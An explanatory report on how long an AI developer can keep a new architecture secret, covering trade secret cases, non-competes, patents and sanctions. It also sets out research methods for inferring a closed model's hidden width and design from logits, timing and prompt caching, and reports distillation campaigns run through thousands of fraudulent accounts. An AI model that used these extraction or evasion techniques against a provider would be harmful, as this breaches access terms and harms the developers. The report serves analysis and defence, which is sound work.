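The law firm argues that AI makes proof especially difficult because even the developers don't understand how their models work. This seems to confuse what a network learns with its architecture. Nobody can fully explain what a trained network has learned, but engineers wrote its attention mechanism in code, and an expert who could read the code would recognise the mechanism quickly. Proof is difficult because the owner of a secret can't demand the rival's code until its suit has survived an early motion to dismiss, which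 requires specific facts about what the rival did.

Even the rival's code would show only that both companies use the same design. The owner would need the rival's research records to rule out independent discovery. Those records should show who proposed the mechanism and when tests began, and they may become more complete as AI agents run more experiments and log their work. Better records would also help an honest rival prove it found the design itself.

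### xAI's suits

xAI sued one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer access law and committing fraud. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI says he uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. FBI agents had searched his home and seized his computers the day before xAI filed the suit.

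Less than a week after the filing, a judge temporarily barred Li from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Li has denied wrongdoing, and xAI's case against him was still pending in June 2026. The law worked fast enough to matter here, but it depended on evidence of copied files.

xAI's separate suit against OpenAI failed. Eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging them to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI hadn't said what OpenAI itself had done wrong, as Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports. xAI had pointed out that several of the departing employees were in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted app, but it didn't allege that OpenAI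 had received any of its secrets.

xAI then concentrated on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version permanently on 15 June. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that such questions don't show that OpenAI wanted anything confidential. In July OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

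Beck Reed Riden notes that xAI's quick success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took. For the company with the new attention mechanism, stopping the engineer would still be worth more than a strong claim for damages years later.

Apple's suit against OpenAI may show whether a larger pattern of departures is enough. Apple sued in July 2026 and later accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. In October OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files to Apple. Neither company has proved its claims in court.

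### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large AI models. He copied the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

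A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of such proof but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial linked Ding's Chinese colleagues to the government.

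Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000. Ding is appealing.

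His lawyers had argued that Google suffered no actual loss. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), they told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The light sentence may therefore be a poor guide to how a court would sentence someone whose theft let a rival catch up.

The Ding case shows how slow criminal law is. Ding made his first uploads 22 months before his arrest and more than three and a half years before his conviction. Prosecutors had a record of more than 2,000 stolen pages, but someone who memorised one page about an attention mechanism would be much harder to convict. The prospect of prison probably still deters some people.

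### Non-competes

A non-compete clause avoids most of these problems of proof, because the company only has to show that a former employee has joined a competitor, which is usually easy to find out. The clause can therefore delay a leak even if nobody copies a file.

A San Francisco company can't hold its employees to non-competes. California has refused to enforce them against employees since 1872, and since 2024 state law has declared them void even if they were signed elsewhere. The main exception covers people who sell a business, so a laboratory that buys a start-up could bind the founders, but not the engineers it hires in the ordinary way.

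The US Federal Trade Commission tried to impose a similar ban on non-competes for almost all American workers in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Non-compete law still differs from state to state, but this matters little to companies whose researchers are mostly in California.

English courts enforce non-competes if they protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and are no wider than reasonably necessary. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but never legislated for it. In November 2025 it consulted on options ranging from a cap to a complete ban.

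In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes in Britain, which typically lasted six months for some staff and up to a year for senior researchers. Some staff received full pay during that time. Google said it used non-competes selectively and its contracts were in line with the market. A researcher who moved to California might be able to ignore the clause there, but could still face an injunction from an English court.

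#### How much they reduce movement

The best-known evidence comes from Michigan, which repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of an antitrust reform. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming compared inventors in Michigan with inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes. They counted a job move whenever an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies, and allowed for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy.

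Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to the others. The effect was stronger for people with skills specific to one firm and for those in narrow technical fields. Someone who has spent years on one laboratory's architecture fits both descriptions. The comparison is fairly convincing because the repeal was accidental, so employers hadn't lobbied for it in response to people leaving. The estimate averages in inventors who hadn't signed a non-compete, so the effect on those who had was presumably larger.

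An 8% fall in staff movement would delay a leak only slightly. If 100 people know the secret and one in three of those who move passes it on, the average time to the first leak rises by less than three weeks, from 7.2 months to 7.8. Even a fall twice as large would add less than a month and a half.

The waiting period adds more. The average number of months to the first leak, if insiders leave at the same rate as before but those with a non-compete must wait before they start at the rival, would be:

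| Share of insiders with a non-compete | Six-month wait | Twelve-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Half | 10 | 11 |
| All | 13 | 19 |

If half the insiders work in California, a twelve-month non-compete for the rest adds only about four months to the developer's lead, because a rival can hire from the unrestricted half. To get the full benefit, the developer would have to keep everyone who knew the secret in a place where non-competes can be enforced, such as London, and stop them from talking to friends at other companies until the non-competes expired.

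The restrictions also have drawbacks for the employer. It may have to pay people to do nothing, and candidates with other offers may refuse a contract that could keep them out of such a fast-moving field for a year.

### Patents

The company could instead patent the attention mechanism. An American patent lasts up to 20 years from filing and, unlike trade secret law, applies even to rivals that discover the same thing independently. In return, the application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled engineer to use it. The Patent Office normally publishes applications after 18 months.

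The company can delay choosing between secrecy and a patent. In *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), an appeals court held that an inventor can no longer patent a secret process after selling products made with it for more than a year. So the company could probably sell access to its new model for up to a year before filing, then keep the design secret for another 18 months. But it could lose its chance of a patent if a competitor published the mechanism or filed first.

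#### Whether an attention mechanism qualifies

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014) that nobody can patent an abstract idea merely by carrying it out on a computer. Courts ask whether the patent claims an abstract idea, such as a mathematical formula, and if so, whether the claim adds something inventive. This test makes an attention mechanism harder to patent, because the mechanism is a series of mathematical operations that a computer performs.

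*Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) was the first major appeal on machine learning under this test. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and decide which television programmes to show in which cities. The court held that applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data doesn't qualify for a patent. It left more room for patents on inventions that improve the machine learning itself.

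*Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) concerned Google DeepMind's application to patent one such invention, a way of training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. A Patent Office panel that included the office's director ruled that the method was eligible for a patent because it improved how the model worked, but left in place a separate rejection for obviousness. The office later made the decision binding on its own judges, though courts can still disagree.

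A mechanism that cuts training compute tenfold resembles DeepMind's application more than Recentive's patents, so it would probably be eligible for a patent. Patenting could be harder if AI agents did most of the inventing, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor. Trade secret law doesn't require an inventor, so it could still protect a design that came entirely from an AI system.

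#### Enforcing a patent against a closed model

Once the Patent Office publishes a patent application, any competitor can read how the design works. If a competitor copies the design in a closed model, the patent holder may never find out. Patents are easier to enforce against open-weight models, because their architecture is visible. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers outside the reach of an American patent, but the patent holder could sue American firms that run those models.

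A patent might not restore the lead even if the company detected the copying. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American courts have not automatically granted injunctions to patent owners who win. A court could instead order the rival to pay royalties, which would compensate the company but let the rival keep its better model.

Google's transformer patent shows how little exclusivity a patent can give. Google first applied in May 2017 and received the patent in October 2019. By then it had published the design, and OpenAI had released GPT and GPT-2. The main claims cover a network with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. GPT models have only a decoder, so they may fall outside those claims, though Google later obtained a patent on decoder networks too.

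Google isn't known to have sued any rival AI developer over these patents. It may have wanted them mainly for defence, since a competitor that sued Google could face a claim in return.

### Enforcement across borders

These protections are all weaker against a rival in China. A Chinese developer can hire someone who worked in California without worrying about a non-compete, and an American patent doesn't cover training done entirely in China. Trade secret law reaches further, because the federal act can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if part of the theft or use of the secret took place in the United States.

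Motorola used this provision against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia in 2008, and they brought thousands of documents with them. Motorola sued in 2017, and in 2020 a jury awarded it $765 million, which the judge later reduced. In 2024 an appeals court confirmed that the act covered Hytera's sales outside the United States. The award was large, but Hytera had sold competing radios for years by then. Hytera also had American business that a court could threaten.

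An import ban would be less useful against an AI developer than against a manufacturer. The US International Trade Commission can block goods that a foreign company made with stolen secrets, as it did with Chinese railway wheels. But an appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission has no power over digital files sent over the internet, which is how a foreign AI model would reach American users.

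An American company could also sue in China. Chinese courts sometimes protect trade secrets firmly, at least between Chinese companies. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court ordered the electric car maker WM Motor to pay its rival Geely 640 million yuan, or nearly $90 million, after about 40 Geely employees moved to WM. That dispute also took years, and an American AI laboratory would have to show its secret to a foreign court.

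Sanctions do not require a trial. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when thieves or their customers are overseas. In February 2026 the United States first used a law that allows sanctions for significant trade secret theft. In October it applied the law to Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

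The sanctions forbid Americans to invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. They came almost three years after Ding left Google. A start-up that needed American investors would suffer, but a large Chinese laboratory with domestic funding could keep using a stolen architecture.

### How many months the law adds

Trade secret law probably helps a California company mainly by discouraging people from talking. The estimate that one in three movers passes on a usable secret already reflects the effect of trade secret law. Without it, the share might be one in two or two in three. With 100 insiders, the average time to the first leak would then fall from 7.2 months to 4.8 or 3.6, which means the law would delay the first leak by between two and four months.

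That gain is smaller if the secret could also end in another way, such as independent discovery. If those other routes would end it after a year on average, trade secret law adds only one or two months. For a laboratory whose insiders all work in London under non-competes of six to twelve months, the same calculation gives a total gain of about four to six months.

These figures rest on guesses about how many people would talk, but they are more realistic estimates of the delay than the years that lawsuits take. An occasional early injunction, like the one against Li, could preserve more of the lead. Patents probably add nothing for an architecture inside a closed model. The law would add close to zero months against a Chinese developer that already has the design. Overall, the law plausibly lengthens a Californian company's lead over its American rivals by one to four months.

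## Inferring an architecture from a model's behaviour

A rival can study a secret architecture without hiring anyone, because the developer has to sell access to its model to earn money from it. Customers see the model's text, speed and price, and sometimes the probability it gave to each token. Rivals can usually study this information lawfully.

### What the output scores reveal

The most precise inference uses the last step of the model's calculation. The earlier layers turn a prompt into a hidden vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies this vector by a fixed table of weights to score every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

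The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. Meta's original LLaMA models had widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the same few thousand numbers, so the scores can't vary independently.

Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and knows four words. If the hidden vector is (a, b), the score is a for "cat", b for "dog", a + b for "fish" and 2a − b for "bird". Three prompts might give:

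| Prompt | Hidden vector | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the four scores in each row. The third row equals twice the first plus the second, and every later row will also be a combination of the first two. The outsider can conclude that the hidden width is 2 without knowing the hidden vectors or the weights. If the width were 3, a third row normally wouldn't be a combination of the first two. In general, the outputs span a space whose dimension equals the hidden width.

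Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this idea to five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Finding the widths of two older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), cost $1 and $2, and finding those of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that every width was exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the ones for GPT-3.5. For less than $20, they also recovered the whole final layer of ada and babbage, except that they couldn't tell how the hidden numbers were mixed together.

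Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. For under $1,000, they estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's width was at most about 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. Transformers of that width typically have about 7 billion parameters, but a mixture of experts could have many more.

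Both teams relied on a feature that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the method harder or more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider that still revealed token probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

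#### Why the method stops at the last layer

The hidden width reveals almost nothing about the architecture. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2024 that the result holds whatever kind of neural network produces the hidden vector, so an LSTM and a transformer of the same width would look the same. They also doubted that a competitor could improve its own model by learning the width of someone else's.

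The earlier layers are much harder to reach because their operations aren't linear, so outputs don't combine as simply as they do in the toy example. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method past the final layer. A developer can also fake the width by adding random numbers to the hidden vector. In one test, the researchers made a model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

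For a large model, it is impractical to work out even the last layer completely. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before the final layer, so their outputs lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. The shape of the ellipse would reveal how the final layer mixes the hidden numbers, but the number of outputs needed to find it grows with the square of the vector's width. For a width of 8,192, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that about 34 million outputs would be needed, which would cost more than $16 million at the prices of a GPT-4-class model. They estimated that fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years of computing.

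*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer API restrictions don't completely hide a model's width. The method uses only the probability of each token the model produces, collecting these until there are enough to compare outputs. On 32 open models, its width estimates were off by 23% on average, and four were exactly right.

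A typical estimate with this method took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The method fails if a provider returns text without any probabilities, as most major providers apparently did by late 2025.

### What speed reveals

Customers can always time a model's replies. *Mirage* (2026) distinguishes the wait for the first token, which mostly reflects queueing and the time the model takes to process the prompt, from the gaps between later tokens, which reflect how fast the model generates text.

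The time a transformer takes to read a long prompt depends heavily on its design. Attention compares every token with the others, so doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples the work. Ellis and colleagues use the approximation

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α,

where T is the time, L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt and d is the hidden width. They estimated β and α from models whose designs they knew. With an accurate width, they could then estimate the number of layers and the number of parameters with average errors of about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

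How processing time grows with input length could be more useful to a rival than the size estimate. If standard attention takes 1 second for 100,000 tokens, it takes about 4 seconds for 200,000 and 16 for 400,000. A design whose work grows in proportion to length would take 1, 2 and 4 seconds. A chip twice as fast would halve all these times but wouldn't change how they grow with length. In practice, other parts of the network, queues and the way a provider divides work between chips all make the two patterns harder to tell apart.

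In the tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models had a different timing slope from the others, probably because their published design replaces most of the standard attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. But the slope also depends on chips and software, so an odd slope in a closed model would have several possible explanations. The largest model tested had only 30 billion parameters, and the researchers haven't shown that the timing method works across the varied systems that commercial providers use.

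Response times have revealed one undisclosed design choice in a commercial model. Providers often store the work a model has done on a prompt so they can answer faster when another prompt begins the same way. If the prompts end differently, the stored work can be reused only if each token depends on earlier tokens, not later ones, as in a decoder-only transformer. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found this speedup in an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. They concluded that the model was decoder-only, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

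That inference was possible because the researchers already knew both candidate designs and how each would behave. With a completely new architecture, outsiders wouldn't know what pattern to look for. After Gu and colleagues reported their results to providers, at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing stored work between customers. Ending that sharing protects customers' privacy, but a customer could still repeat the test on their own prompts.

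An architecture that does more computation on some inputs than on others, such as difficult words, might also reveal itself through an uneven pace. Speculative decoding, which the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) discusses, leaks information in a similar way. A quick method drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them together. The number of drafted tokens it accepts varies with the text and affects the size of the data packets. Researchers have used this variation to identify customers' queries with more than 90% accuracy.

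### What knowledge and price reveal

Outsiders can also estimate a model's size by testing its factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. A model can't work out the answers by reasoning, so it has to store them in its weights. Across 93 open models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

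The results are very approximate. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals also distort the scores. The size estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is about a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.5, a drop Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated models' minimum sizes from how well they continued 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*. These minimums can be far below the true size. One open model with a trillion parameters had a minimum of 111 billion. GPT-4.1 has the same minimum, while Li's central estimate for it is 2.2 trillion, about 20 times as high. Both figures could be correct, but a rival would learn little from them about the model's actual size.

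A model's price and speed depend mostly on how much of the network runs for each token, while memory tests better track the total number of parameters. A gap between the two size estimates can suggest sparse activation, as in a mixture of experts. If memory tests suggest a trillion parameters but price and speed suggest 50 billion, perhaps a twentieth of the network is active at a time.

That fraction would be very uncertain. Li puts the error in estimates from price and speed at a factor of two or more, and the error in the memory test at about three. If the errors compound, the active share could range from under 1% to 30%. Price and speed could also mislead if the company is selling at a loss or running the model on better chips. At best, the comparison shows that the model is sparse, but not how it selects which parts to use, which is where a new idea might lie.

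Other clues are weaker still. A company that suddenly accepts prompts ten times longer without raising its price per token may have found a cheap way to handle them, or it may be searching the text and showing the model only the relevant parts. A model that follows the gist of a long book but misquotes its early pages may be compressing the text into a fixed-size memory, though poor training on long documents could cause the same mistakes. Large orders for high-memory chips might mean a very large model, long prompts or just more customers.

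These clues don't reveal the training recipe. Two companies could train the same architecture on different data, in a different order and with different settings, and produce models that run at exactly the same speed. Quite different architectures can also produce similar text. The clues are useful because they narrow a search. If a laboratory had 20 plausible designs, one of which worked, a timing curve that ruled out 15 of the failures would cut the average number of tests needed to find the working design from 10.5 to 3.

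### Knowing that something is possible

The most valuable thing a rival can learn from a released model may be that a new capability is possible. Suppose a full-scale test of an unusual design costs $50 million and success would be worth $1 billion. If the rival thinks the chance of success is 2%, the expected return is $20 million and the test isn't worth running. If the released model raises that estimate to 20%, the expected return is $200 million and the test is worth running.

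This knowledge also makes researchers more persistent. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of design can work. Even if it can, each attempt has a 70% chance of failing because of some detail. After five failures, the team should put the chance that the design can work at 14%, and it will probably give up. A team that knows from a competitor's product that the design can work also knows that its own attempts failed because of details, so it has a good reason to try a sixth time.

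Competitors benefit from knowing that a technology works, but they also need to know how to build it. The announcement of the TEA laser in 1970 removed any doubt that the principle worked, but laboratories still couldn't build one from written descriptions alone. Similarly, other laboratories learned from OpenAI's release of o1 that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort, though they still had to find a method.

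Outsiders learn much less from a new model if they can't tell what made it better. Nikolić points out that without knowing a model's size, nobody can determine whether its advantage comes from a better algorithm, better data or more parameters. A reliable size estimate would help rule out more parameters as the explanation, but not better data.

### Which architectures leave traces

Some changes in design would be much easier to notice than others:

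| Change in design | What customers might notice | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper attention | The wait for a reply grows slowly as prompts get longer | Stored work from earlier prompts |
| Sparse activation | Broad knowledge at a low price | Better chips or a subsidy |
| Extra computation on hard tokens | Uneven gaps between tokens | Busy servers, speculative decoding |
| Learning that continues after release | New skills that last between conversations | Saved notes that the system adds to each prompt |
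| Faster learning during training | A better model | More compute or better data |

The last row is the most favourable for a company with a secret. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a new architecture could cut it tenfold by needing a tenth of either. If it achieves the same ability with a tenth of the parameters, the finished model will be much cheaper and faster to run and will probably know fewer obscure facts than its other abilities would suggest, all of which rivals could notice.

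If the architecture instead learns as much from a tenth of the tokens, the finished model may have the same size, speed and running cost as an ordinary one. The company could spend the savings on a larger training run, and outsiders would see only a better model, which they might well attribute to more chips. Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models, as one would expect if a company had hidden efficient methods.

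An architecture can greatly improve efficiency and leave hardly any trace in a model's behaviour. But rivals that notice only an unexplained improvement may still start searching harder, even if they don't know where to look.

### What a company can hide

Hiding token probabilities doesn't conceal the hidden width if customers can still raise or lower the scores of tokens they choose. They can work out the scores from which tokens the model then picks, though Carlini and colleagues found that this costs more. Removing both features would stop all of these methods, but some customers use score adjustments to control what the model writes. To hide the model's speed, a company could send tokens at a fixed, slower pace or delay short replies to match the time taken by long ones, but this would harm the product more. It could also keep its prices high so that they didn't reveal how cheap the model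 was to run, which might even be profitable until a competitor undercut it.

Many companies also hide the text in which a model reasons before it answers, or show only a summary. This conceals how the model breaks problems down and corrects its mistakes, information that could help a rival copy the training method. It also prevents rivals from training their own models on the text. It does less to protect an architecture, because the text doesn't describe the network that produced it.

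One exception would be a design that did most of its reasoning inside the network instead of writing out long chains of text. Customers who could see the written reasoning would notice that it was unusually short for a difficult problem. If the company hid the text but charged for each token of it, the bill would still show how short it was.

Hidden reasoning can also distort estimates of a model's size. Nikolić excluded models whose reasoning can't be switched off, because it could improve their scores. In Li's tests, turning reasoning on raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17 percentage points, which made the model look about 12 times larger.

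A company that uses its best model only internally exposes none of these signals. It may still reveal that a breakthrough is possible if it publishes what the model can do. When OpenAI and Anthropic released loss curves in late 2026, every competitor learned that large improvements in pretraining were achievable, but had no model to examine.

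## Distillation

A rival that can't work out a model's secret architecture can still copy some of what the model does. In distillation, a developer trains its own model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Toner (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. A developer can also distill a competitor's model if it can get access.

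### How it works

Suppose a follower wants its model to fix software bugs as well as the leader's does. It collects 100,000 bugs and asks the leader's model to fix each one and explain its steps. It runs the corrected programs, throws away the answers that fail its tests, removes duplicates and trains its own model on the rest.

The training works much like pretraining, with the teacher's answers as the text to predict. Lowering the loss makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. Most providers now hide these probabilities, so a follower usually has only the text to learn from.

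*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes further uses for a teacher model, which can generate new problems, clean up training data from other sources, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A strong grader is especially useful for work that a simple test can't check, such as translating a large program into another programming language.

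### Why the architecture stays secret

Distillation doesn't depend on how the teacher produced its answer, and the student keeps the architecture its developer gave it. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, counts architectures among a company's algorithmic secrets and treats distillation mainly as a threat to the company's training data. Distillation can speed up or replace parts of a follower's training, but it can't copy an entire model.

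A distilled model doesn't improve when the leader uses its architecture to train a better model, so the follower has to copy every new release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new Claude model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

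The follower may also pay more to run a model of the same ability. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses for that token. If the secret architecture needs 50 billion active parameters where an ordinary one needs 500 billion, a student with the ordinary architecture that matches the teacher will cost about ten times as much to run. The follower could train a smaller student, but it would be less capable.

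### How much ability passes to the student

In January 2025, DeepSeek ran one of the clearest distillation experiments, using its reasoning model R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and training several of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores on AIME and MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
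|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student fell much further short of R1 on GPQA than on MATH, where the scores suggest that almost all of R1's ability had transferred. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The largest student kept 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept 19%.

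DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without R1's answers. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. That model scored 47% on AIME, well below the distilled model's 72.6%.

These student models specialised in reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about the full range of a frontier model's abilities. Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and found it patchy. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. But distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the gain from distillation. In another comparison, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though small models tend to be worse at recalling a lot of facts.

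Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If the cut is three- to fivefold and the leader's architecture gives a tenfold advantage, the remaining gap is a factor of two to three, and the lead over a follower with equal compute shrinks from ten months to three to five months. The lead shrinks this way only for models the leader has released, and only once the follower has collected their outputs and trained on them.

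The gain also depends on which outputs the follower can get. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks in which student models that learned from a teacher's exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries of it. Some of the work also can't be copied. Epoch AI cites the view of Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many different settings.

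### Which architectural advantages a follower can copy

If a secret architecture only makes training cheaper, distillation passes much of the benefit to followers. They might find it almost impossible to infer the architecture from the model's speed or price, but they don't need to. The leader has used the savings to train a more capable model, and followers can buy that model's answers and train on them.

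A new kind of ability could be much harder to copy. Suppose the leader's model keeps learning after its release, and masters an accounting firm's software by working there for six months. A follower could train a student model on its answers, but the student would only know the software as it was when the follower collected them. When the firm changed its software, the leader's model would adapt and the student wouldn't, because training on the answers doesn't copy the mechanism that lets the leader's model learn.

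Even this protection may be incomplete. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), DeepMind researchers trained a transformer on long records of another system learning simple tasks, from early failures to later successes. The transformer then improved at new tasks of the same kind by using a record of its own recent attempts, without any change to its weights. A follower that collected enough transcripts of the leader's model getting better at its job might copy some of that model's ability to learn. But the DeepMind tasks were far simpler than accounting, and the transformer had to keep its experience in its input, so six months of work would require an enormous input.

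An architecture that reads very long documents cheaply is an intermediate case. The follower's student model could learn to give similar answers about such documents. But with standard attention, a document ten times as long requires about 100 times as much computation for attention, so the follower might be unable to match the leader's price.

### What American companies have alleged

OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google reported a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning, but didn't say who was behind it.

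Later that month, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell access to in China. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

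Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers. The numbers cover different lengths of time, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
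| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek averaged almost six times as many exchanges a day in that fortnight as Anthropic had attributed to it in total in its February disclosure. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a service that resold access to American models in order to collect such transcripts.

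Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. They saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the totals also include exchanges used only to serve customers.

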